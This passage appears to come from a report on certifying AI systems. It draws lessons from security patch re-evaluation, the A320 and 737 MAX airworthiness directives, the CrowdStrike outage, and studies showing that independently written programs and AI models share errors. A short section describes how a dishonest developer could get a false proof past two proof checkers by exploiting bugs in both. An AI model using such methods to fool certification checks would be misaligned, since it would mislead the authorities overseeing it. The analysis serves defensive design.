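The amendment also makes an old conflict between fixing a product and keeping it certified more explicit. It lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, and major changes should go through re-evaluation. Until the laboratory finishes, customers can choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. If the law requires a certified product, they may have to keep using the flawed one.

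There is a good argument for this rule, because developers write security patches in a hurry and can get them wrong, as happened with some of the first corrections for WPA2. A vendor could also label an unrelated change as a security fix to avoid scrutiny. But evaluating a product for the first time can take months or years, and attackers can start work as soon as the flaw is public. For a remotely exploitable flaw like ROCA, waiting for the new certificate would usually be more dangerous than installing the patch without one.

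The conflict gets worse when the flaw is in a shared component. Suppose 77 products that depend on one chip all need re-evaluation, each takes three months, and the laboratories can handle ten at a time. The last vendors would wait two years. If the same 77 products had developed unrelated flaws over a decade, the laboratories could have re-evaluated them with little delay. An authority that approves a shared component should therefore plan in advance how to renew every dependent certificate at once, and which products should come first.

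One way to reduce the delay is to evaluate, before an emergency, a vendor's procedure for making and distributing patches. EUCC certification reports must state whether a product has such a procedure and the result of its assessment. Staaf (2026), in a scheme document for the Swedish certification company Combitech, recommends a 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 9569, as a source of requirements for patch management. Early evaluation lets customers install a correction sooner, but they have to trust the vendor's process when the vendor is under the most pressure.

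For AI systems, machine-checked proofs could make it easier to choose between the certified version and the corrected one. If a vendor can produce a new proof for the patched program, an authority can check it in minutes or hours and certify the patched version soon after. If the error is in the specification, though, people would first have to agree on a better one, and a proof checker can't speed that up.

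## Aircraft recalls by airworthiness directive: the 737 MAX and the A320

Withdrawing a smart card's certificate doesn't stop anyone from using the card, but aviation authorities can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of a given design. In November 2025 such an order required airlines to change the flight-control computers or software on thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft, and they finished almost all of them within three days. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose certification relied partly on a wrong assumption about pilots, was grounded for 20 months.

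### From a defect report to the last aircraft

The process usually starts with a report. Under the US rule 14 CFR 21.3, a manufacturer must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about certain kinds of failure within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. These failures include any flight-control defect that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. Under the EU's equivalent, Part 21, the manufacturer has 72 hours to report after it identifies a possible unsafe condition. Airlines must report serious defects too.

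eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the online text of the US regulation, then requires the authority to find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and that it is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design before it can issue a directive. The second finding distinguishes a common-mode failure from a fault in one aircraft. If a mechanic damages a part during a repair, the airline has to fix that aircraft, but if the design makes the part crack, every aircraft with that part needs attention. Part 21 contains a similar test and also requires the manufacturer to propose a correction.

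A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how an aircraft flies, and it sets a deadline. The design keeps its certificate, but an affected aircraft may fly only as the directive allows. In the US, each flight that breaks this rule is a separate violation. The authority can therefore attach a new condition to a certificate instead of leaving it alone or withdrawing it from a whole fleet.

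Two exceptions make strict deadlines workable. First, an owner can propose another way of correcting the problem, which the authority may approve as an alternative method of compliance. This is useful when the standard instructions no longer fit a modified aircraft, since the modification doesn't exempt it from the directive. Second, the authority can permit repositioning flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) allows an unrepaired A320 up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics can work on it, provided it stays within the normal distance of an airport where it could land.

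The authority normally publishes a draft and considers comments before making the order binding, but it can skip this step in an emergency. The FAA did so for the A320 in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), citing the risk to the flying public, and invited comments after the order had taken effect.

The authority responsible for an aircraft's design usually acts first, and authorities elsewhere decide whether to adopt its order. EASA is responsible for the A320. The FAA's directive requires US operators to comply with EASA's, with a few exceptions. This probably helped the FAA issue its directive on the same day.

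### A nose-down movement over the Gulf

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. These figures come from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which appear in *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025) on NTSB Reports, a site independent of the agency.

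The crew diverted to Tampa. JetBlue then told the FAA that it had identified a fault in one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. These computers control the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The movement probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other, according to the BEA's notice.

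On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A particle that hits a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1. For example, a computer stores the number 2 as 00000010, and if a particle changes the first digit, the number becomes 130.

Aircraft designers have long known about this hazard. One contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, points out that the FAA and EASA already require protection against it. For example, a computer can keep three copies of a critical value and use the value that at least two of them share. The contributor guesses that the latest ELAC software, version L104, added functions without protecting the data they needed.

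That guess fits the evidence fairly well, though no investigator has confirmed it. Airbus stated in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, that the problem was limited to L104 on one model of computer, the ELAC B. Earlier software on the same hardware was unaffected. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

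### About 6,000 aircraft in three days

Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day. EASA's original directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), defined the affected computer and its replacement in one line each, which left little room for argument about what counted as a repair.

Whether an aircraft needed the repair depended on its model and equipment as well as its software version. Airbus' alert covered all newer A320neo-family aircraft with L104, but older models with L104 only if they also had upturned wingtips, called sharklets, or a function that reduces the load on the wings. This suggests that the danger depended partly on the wing. The FAA estimated that its directive applied to 2,007 US aircraft, of which only about 550 might need work. An authority that recorded only the number of aircraft of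 each model could have grounded nearly four times as many as necessary.

On many aircraft, mechanics could load L103+ directly. They switched off one ELAC while updating the other, checked the part number, then repeated the steps for the second ELAC. If the computer or the aircraft didn't support direct loading, they had to replace both ELACs with units that already held L103+. Airbus allowed three hours of labour.

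Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a brief stop to return to the earlier software. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that older aircraft were more likely to need different hardware, and that repaired and unaffected A320s kept flying. On 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the fix. Airbus could compile this figure quickly partly because it had asked every airline to confirm when it had finished the work.

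| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The nose of flight 1230 pitches down, and the NTSB learns of it the same day |
| 28 November | Airbus alerts airlines, and EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 aircraft still need the repair |
| 17 December | Airbus publishes service bulletins with fuller repair instructions |
| 16 April 2026 | EASA proposes a revised directive, with two weeks for comments |
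| 8 July 2026 | EASA issues the revised directive, which takes effect on 22 July |

The table also gives some idea of how much time an emergency procedure saves. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) started the normal procedure for a non-urgent revision, and EASA issued the final text 83 days later. In contrast, it issued the emergency directive within hours of Airbus' alert.

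Airlines flew aircraft with the flaw for 29 days between the incident and the alert. During that time, investigators examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, in France. Issuing the order sooner would have meant deciding with less evidence, and stopping every A320 in early November would have grounded thousands that didn't have L104.

The FAA estimated the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the US fleet. That is less than a third of the cost of one day of the 1979 shutdown at Maine Yankee. The estimate leaves out parts and cancelled flights, so the true cost was higher.

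### What investigators have found since

The cause is not settled. The NTSB's findings describe a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, and EASA used similarly cautious language in July 2026. Investigators sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing and brought in Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of navigation sensors, as a technical adviser. They were evidently looking at more than one computer, though LITEF's role doesn't mean they suspect its equipment.

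FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* points out that a suspicion about solar particles was enough to ground half the world's A320-family fleet. Regulators lost confidence in the computer before anyone had established what happened on flight 1230. Grounding the aircraft was probably the right decision, because most needed only a few hours' work and the worst case was a structural failure in flight. The case for waiting would have been much stronger if the repair had taken months.

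### Why L103+ made the recall fast

Returning to an earlier version is fast because most of the slow work is already done. L103+ already had approval and a record of use, mechanics had instructions for installing it, and at least some airlines and suppliers had units that contained it. Airbus didn't have to find the exact fault in L104, write and test a correction, or persuade EASA that the correction was safe. It only needed to be confident that the flaw was new in L104.

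Aircraft that went back from L104 to L103+ lost safety improvements. Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight, according to its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose in one of the aircraft's backup control modes, which delayed a possible stall. It also kept other protections working after certain double failures. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) no longer offers L104.

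The choice of earlier version also mattered, because previous directives had ordered airlines to install newer ELAC software to correct older problems. An airline that went back too far could have reintroduced one of them. In one such case, a proposal published by the US Department of Transportation would have required a version that better detected blocked angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. According to EASA's revised directive, two other directives also restrict which ELACs operators may install.

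The revised directive still bans reinstalling L104 but allows later computers that Airbus approves, so airlines don't have to keep L103+ indefinitely. It also gives them seven days to amend the flight manual so that pilots' instructions match the protections their aircraft has.

AI developers could keep earlier certified versions of their systems for the same reason. This would work if the flaw was in the new system, S, but if it was in the shared proof checker or specification, the earlier version would have passed the same faulty check, and its certificate might be no better supported than the new one's.

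### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

The 737 MAX had no safe earlier version to return to, because the faulty design had been in service since the first passenger flight in 2017. The problem was a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did this when an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

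On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment rated this a "major" hazard in normal flight, the mildest of the three serious categories that US certification guidance uses. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, described in the NTSB's September 2019 recommendation report, that pilots would recognize the problem, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorized procedure if necessary.

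The rating also affected how reliable MCAS had to be. The guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. An assumption that leads to a catastrophic failure being rated as major therefore makes the permitted rate 10,000 times higher. US rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a correct assessment would probably have ruled out relying on one sensor.

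The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had expected pilots to respond to MCAS within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten.

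The tests also made the pilots' task too easy. When Boeing used a simulator to check the hazard rating, it moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that would make MCAS move it. A false high reading from the sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and can trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't examined how all these alerts together would affect the pilots. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems was real while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

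In the terms of the robot arm example, the pilot modelled in M faced one clear fault and quickly responded correctly. MCAS behaved as its designers intended. Finding the error required simulating the complete failure with ordinary pilots and measuring their response.

### A first directive built on the same assumption

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. It required the flight manual to tell pilots to respond to this failure with the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but it didn't require any change to MCAS. The remedy therefore depended on pilots recognizing the failure and responding correctly, although the crash had given the FAA a reason to doubt that they would.

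An FAA risk analysis the following month estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. According to the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, even this estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required. They apparently couldn't move the stabilizer back by hand at the aircraft's high speed, and MCAS acted again after the power came back on.

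A temporary remedy needs its own safety case. The FAA could defend its November directive on the ground that airlines could carry it out immediately, but the safety case should have included simulator trials. Similarly, if an authority learns that its accredited world model overestimates how well human supervisors respond to an AI system, a notice telling them to respond faster would be a poor remedy.

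### Grounding and return

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had approved the design, acted on 13 March, after several other authorities. It used an emergency order instead of an airworthiness directive because there was not yet a correction that airlines could make. The other authorities' independence was useful, since an authority that has approved a design may find it harder to accept that the approval was wrong.

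On 18 November 2020 the FAA ended the grounding of the 737 MAX and issued a directive, AD 2020-24-02, which set out the work each aircraft needed before it could return to service.

| Required change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| New flight-control software that compares both sensors, normally lets MCAS act only once per event and limits its force | One false reading could activate MCAS repeatedly, and pilots might not be able to overpower it |
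| New display software | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display |
| Revised procedures in the flight manual | Crews needed clearer instructions for a moving stabilizer and unreliable instruments |
| Separated wiring for the stabilizer | A short circuit could have moved the stabilizer |
| A sensor test and a flight before returning to service | Many aircraft had been in storage for more than a year |

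The FAA also approved new pilot training that included simulator time. The software was probably the most important change, because it made the aircraft depend less on pilots responding quickly and correctly. If nobody can reliably bound an assumption, redesigning the system to depend less on it may be safer than trying to refine the estimate.

Other authorities did their own reviews. EASA cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. These separate reviews made the recall slower and less uniform than the A320's, but a second review was much more valuable after a failed certification than it would have been for the A320's return to L103+ software.

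### The same assumption in other aircraft

Boeing's assumptions about pilots drew on FAA guidance, so other manufacturers could have made similar ones. The NTSB recognized this in September 2019, when it issued seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider the MAX assessments, accounting for all the alerts a pilot might face at once, and to have manufacturers do the same for all other US-certified airliners. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and set standards for systems that help crews identify the real fault among many alerts.

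The changes to the MAX met the first request fairly directly. The other requests progressed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to pay more attention to human factors in certification. It also set a two-year deadline, after which new airliners would need a modern alerting system to be certified. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

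There seems to be no complete public list of which other airliners the manufacturers reassessed and what they found. The US nuclear regulator did better in 1979, when it ordered every reactor owner to report any use of the faulty method for combining earthquake loads. The NTSB asked a similar question, but it can only make recommendations, so the FAA would have had to order manufacturers to answer. An authority that finds a flawed assumption in one certified system should have the power to order a search for it in all the others, with a deadline and published results.

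### Finding and stopping AI software

Airworthiness directives work partly because aircraft are easy to find. Each one has a registration, a known owner and maintenance records, so the FAA could send the A320 directive directly to US operators. A company that runs an AI system only on its own servers could give an authority similar records for every copy. If anyone can download the system, nobody knows how many copies exist, who has modified them or where they are running, so a directive could legally bind owners who never receive it.

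Reporting would be uneven too. On Flight 1230, 22 people were injured, the aircraft had a flight recorder, and the airline had a legal duty to report. An AI system could leak confidential data without anyone noticing, and someone running an unregistered copy has little reason to draw attention to it. An operator with a certificate to protect could keep detailed logs, which might give investigators better evidence than they get from many aircraft incidents. The authority would need to make reporting defects mandatory even when nobody has been hurt.

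An airliner is also hard to fly secretly because it needs an airport, a crew and usually permission from air traffic control, whereas a modified AI system can run in a private data centre in another country. The proof-checking hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would in principle give an authority more power than the FAA has, but it couldn't stop copies from running on older computers without that hardware.

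Even a working stop command needs a safe moment to take effect. Airlines could carry out the A320 order because an aircraft can stay on the ground between flights. A robot arm can often stop just as easily, but an AI system that controls a power grid or a hospital's equipment may have no similar break in its work. An authority would have to make the operator of such a system demonstrate a safe way to hand over control before certifying it. The authority might also need to allow something like a repositioning flight, a short period in which the system could finish essential work under tight limits while a replacement takes over.

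## CrowdStrike, software monocultures and the value of a second checker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker should have rejected the file but approved it, and that one approval covered every customer. A flawed proof checker could cause a similar accident, although no authority had accredited CrowdStrike's checker, and people notice a crashed computer much sooner than an invalid certificate.

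### The 21st field

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, looks for signs of an attack on a computer. Its sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so an error in the sensor can crash the whole machine. (The kernel of a proof assistant is unrelated.) Between sensor releases, CrowdStrike sends out small content files with patterns for the sensor to look for.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash came from a mismatch between a definitions file and the sensor's code. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added patterns for the way programs on a computer exchange data. The definitions file stated that the sensor would supply 21 values for each exchange, so each pattern had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20.

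The missing 21st value did no harm for almost five months. The patterns in CrowdStrike's automated tests and the first four sent to customers all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which had a real condition in that field. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read invalid memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

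The Content Validator, a program that compares each content file with the definitions file, had checked the new patterns. It found nothing wrong because the definitions file specified 21 values. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. In the terms used for certificates, the validator also had a false world model, because it was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. A second validator written by another team would probably have passed the file too if it had relied on the same definitions. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would have exposed the fault.

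CrowdStrike didn't do this. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for sending the patterns out: a stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier patterns. None of the three had involved the sensor reading a 21st value, so they shared a gap even though they look like separate pieces of evidence.

The sensor also had a certificate. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification programme, with the content files current at the time. The July file didn't exist when version 7.11 was certified, so the tests could not have covered it. An authority that certifies AI systems would need a rule for data that changes a system's behaviour after certification, since developers may want to update such data every day.

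### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached computers worldwide. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services such as airlines.

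Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the repair as starting each affected machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and deleting the file. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for doing this by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation.

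The outage would have been much smaller if CrowdStrike had used a staged release, sending the update to a few machines first and continuing only if they kept working. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of the sensor, which went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to content files. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

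After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for content files and let customers decide when to receive them. It also added a check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every new pattern instead of only the first of each type. With staged release, customers in the last group wait longest for protection against a new attack.

Staged rollout also works only if failures are quick and visible. The four earlier patterns would have passed through every stage undetected. Smart cards with the ROCA flaw worked normally for years while their keys were weak, so a trial with a thousand cards would have revealed no problem. If a flawed checker certifies a robot arm that can exceed its speed limit, the arm may still stay within the limit throughout the trial. An authority could stage a new version of a proof checker by running it beside the old one on stored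 proofs and investigating every disagreement. This would catch some new bugs, but not those that both versions have.

### The case against monoculture, and the replies

The best-known warning about shared software came two decades earlier, when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, but says that the seven security specialists who wrote it reached their conclusions independently.

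Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversification. A company with ten identical servers can survive a broken disk, but a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, can disable all ten. Only a different kind of server is likely to survive. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

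This cap would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Falcon isn't an operating system, and the machines that crashed were a tiny share of the total, though the share in particular industries may have been much higher. An authority that wants to limit dependence on one component should count the services that would stop if that component failed, because the number of machines can be misleading.

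Bruce Schneier was one of the seven, but he later criticized the argument. In Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture*, he points out that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thinks that two systems are little better than one, because the diversity that protects South American potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties. He adds that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a second system gives attackers another way in.

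How well his last point applies to proof checkers depends on how an authority uses them. Suppose it splits the 1,000 certificates from the earlier example equally between two checkers, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that voids everything it approved. The chance of losing all 1,000 certificates falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least 500 rises from 1% to 1.99%, and the expected loss is still 10 certificates. A dishonest developer can also submit a false proof to whichever checker has the bug.

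If the authority instead requires both checkers to accept every proof, the developer has to fool both. This mostly removes Schneier's objection, but his point about cost remains, because somebody has to maintain two checkers. An error in either checker can also hold up a valid proof. But if one checker turns out to be flawed, the other has still accepted every certified proof, which gives the authority a reason not to stop a thousand systems overnight.

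Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence given how attackers react. Automated diversity gives each copy of a program small random differences, such as storing its data at different memory addresses. An attack that depends on one address then fails on most machines, and the owner still has only one program to maintain.

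Rearranging a program's memory is a good defense against many worms. It would also make memory-corruption flaws harder to exploit, including the one in the software that runs Lean's official kernel. But it doesn't change a checker's rules. Every copy of Lean's kernel would still have skipped the same check on nested inductive types, and every CrowdStrike sensor would still have had 20 input values.

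### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Requiring two checkers to agree is most useful if they make different mistakes. People long assumed that separately written programs would do so, and built safety systems on that basis. On the Airbus A310, two programs calculated the positions of the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two control programs disagreed.

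Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and produced 241 results for each input. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

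Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognize this case by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers.

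Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem were harder, so people working separately made mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Programs from the two universities also shared faults, which counts against the idea that students had picked up their mistakes from the same teachers.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of its programmers had less than a year's professional experience. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they advised waiting for more evidence before using the method in systems where a failure could endanger lives. They also wrote that the method could still work, though it might be less reliable than the independence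 calculation predicts.

### How much a second checker helps on average

A 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains why separate work doesn't produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a checker wrongly accepts proof x, where the checker is a random choice from all those that different teams might have written. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their checkers wrongly accept x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the proofs that people submit gives:

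P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between proofs, and it is zero only if every proof is equally hard to judge. It can matter even if the two teams don't copy each other or use the same textbooks.

Suppose 1% of proofs are hard, each checker independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly accepting a hard proof, and neither makes mistakes on the rest. Both checkers then fail on a hard proof with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all proofs, or one in ten thousand. Each checker's mean failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent across all proofs, both would fail on only 0.001², or one in a million. Almost all of the actual joint failure rate comes from the variance in failure probability between proofs, which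 is 0.000099.

The second checker therefore reduces errors by a factor of 10, rather than the factor of 1,000 expected if the checkers failed independently. A third would reduce them by another factor of 10. Another checker is still well worth running if it takes half an hour, but a safety case that put the error rate with two checkers at one in a million would understate it by a factor of 100.

Engineers who assess hardware often use a simpler estimate called the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures whose causes would also disable its backup. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 uses and the beta factor is 5%, both fail together about once in 20,000 uses instead of once in a million.

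Two checkers are less likely to fail together if different proofs are hard for each. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, replacing the variance with the covariance between a proof's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. If the hard 1% for one method contained none of the hard 1% for the other, the two checkers in the example would never fail on the same proof. An authority should therefore prefer a second checker with a different design to another one written from the same description.

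To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that two checkers both wrongly accept the same proof less than once in a million, an authority would need about three million representative tests without a joint error. Butler and Finelli make this argument about programs that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, and that other arguments aren't strong enough to make independence an axiom.

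### When someone searches for a failure

All these averages describe proofs that people submit for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants a false certificate would look for proofs that the checkers get wrong. If they can recognize the hard 1%, the chance that an attempt gets past both checkers rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. If the checkers are public, the attacker can also test proofs on their own copies and submit only one that passes, so the authority never sees the failed attempts.

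The second checker then gives complete protection against false proofs if there are none that both checkers accept. If one exists, its rarity only affects how long it takes to find. This makes Butler and Finelli's problem worse, because no number of passed tests can rule out the existence of such a proof.

Two checkers with different bugs can both accept a false proof if it exploits both bugs. This happened when a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean's official kernel and an older version of nanoda. Comparing the two programs' source code might have revealed no shared error.

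A second checker still makes the search harder. The attacker has to find a bug in each program, exploit both in one proof, and submit it before anyone fixes either bug. An authority could make this harder still by keeping one checker private, so that attackers couldn't practise against it. But outsiders couldn't examine the private checker for errors, and it might be worse than the public ones. It would probably be useful as an extra check but a poor replacement for them.

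### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of the same program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

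Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, a much better record than the students'. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Changing the programming language didn't solve the problem. Of the 146 pairs in different languages whose failures Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Like the students' errors with angles, this mistake came from misunderstanding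 geometry, not from a flaw in the specification, although Ron and colleagues traced some rarer failures to an ambiguity there.

They also formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

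Majority voting suits a system that must act at every moment, such as an aircraft's controls. A certifier can require unanimous agreement instead, because it can refuse to decide until somebody has investigated. On the same data, 68% of the possible groups of three programs had no errors under majority voting, while at least 92% would never have agreed unanimously on an error. A group can agree on a wrong answer only if it includes none of the 27 programs that never failed, and only 1,330 of the 17,296 possible groups meet that condition.

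Other studies find similar correlations when models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve.

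In the same study, models that marked other models' answers gave too much credit to those less accurate than themselves, because they counted a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer of a new proof checker could approve a bug for the same reason.

Forecasting errors are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, rather than the 67% expected if their errors were independent. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact figure may no longer hold.

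In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Flagging every disagreement would therefore have caught nearly every error, along with many correct answers. For law questions, a person then has to work out which answer is right. This is easier for a formal proof, because experts can trace the disagreement to a particular step.

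AI-written tests may not provide an independent check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-generated tests clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors varied widely. The AI-generated tests tended to check for the kinds of mistake that AI models make. If one family of models writes both a proof checker and its tests, passing those tests is weaker evidence of the checker's correctness than it seems.

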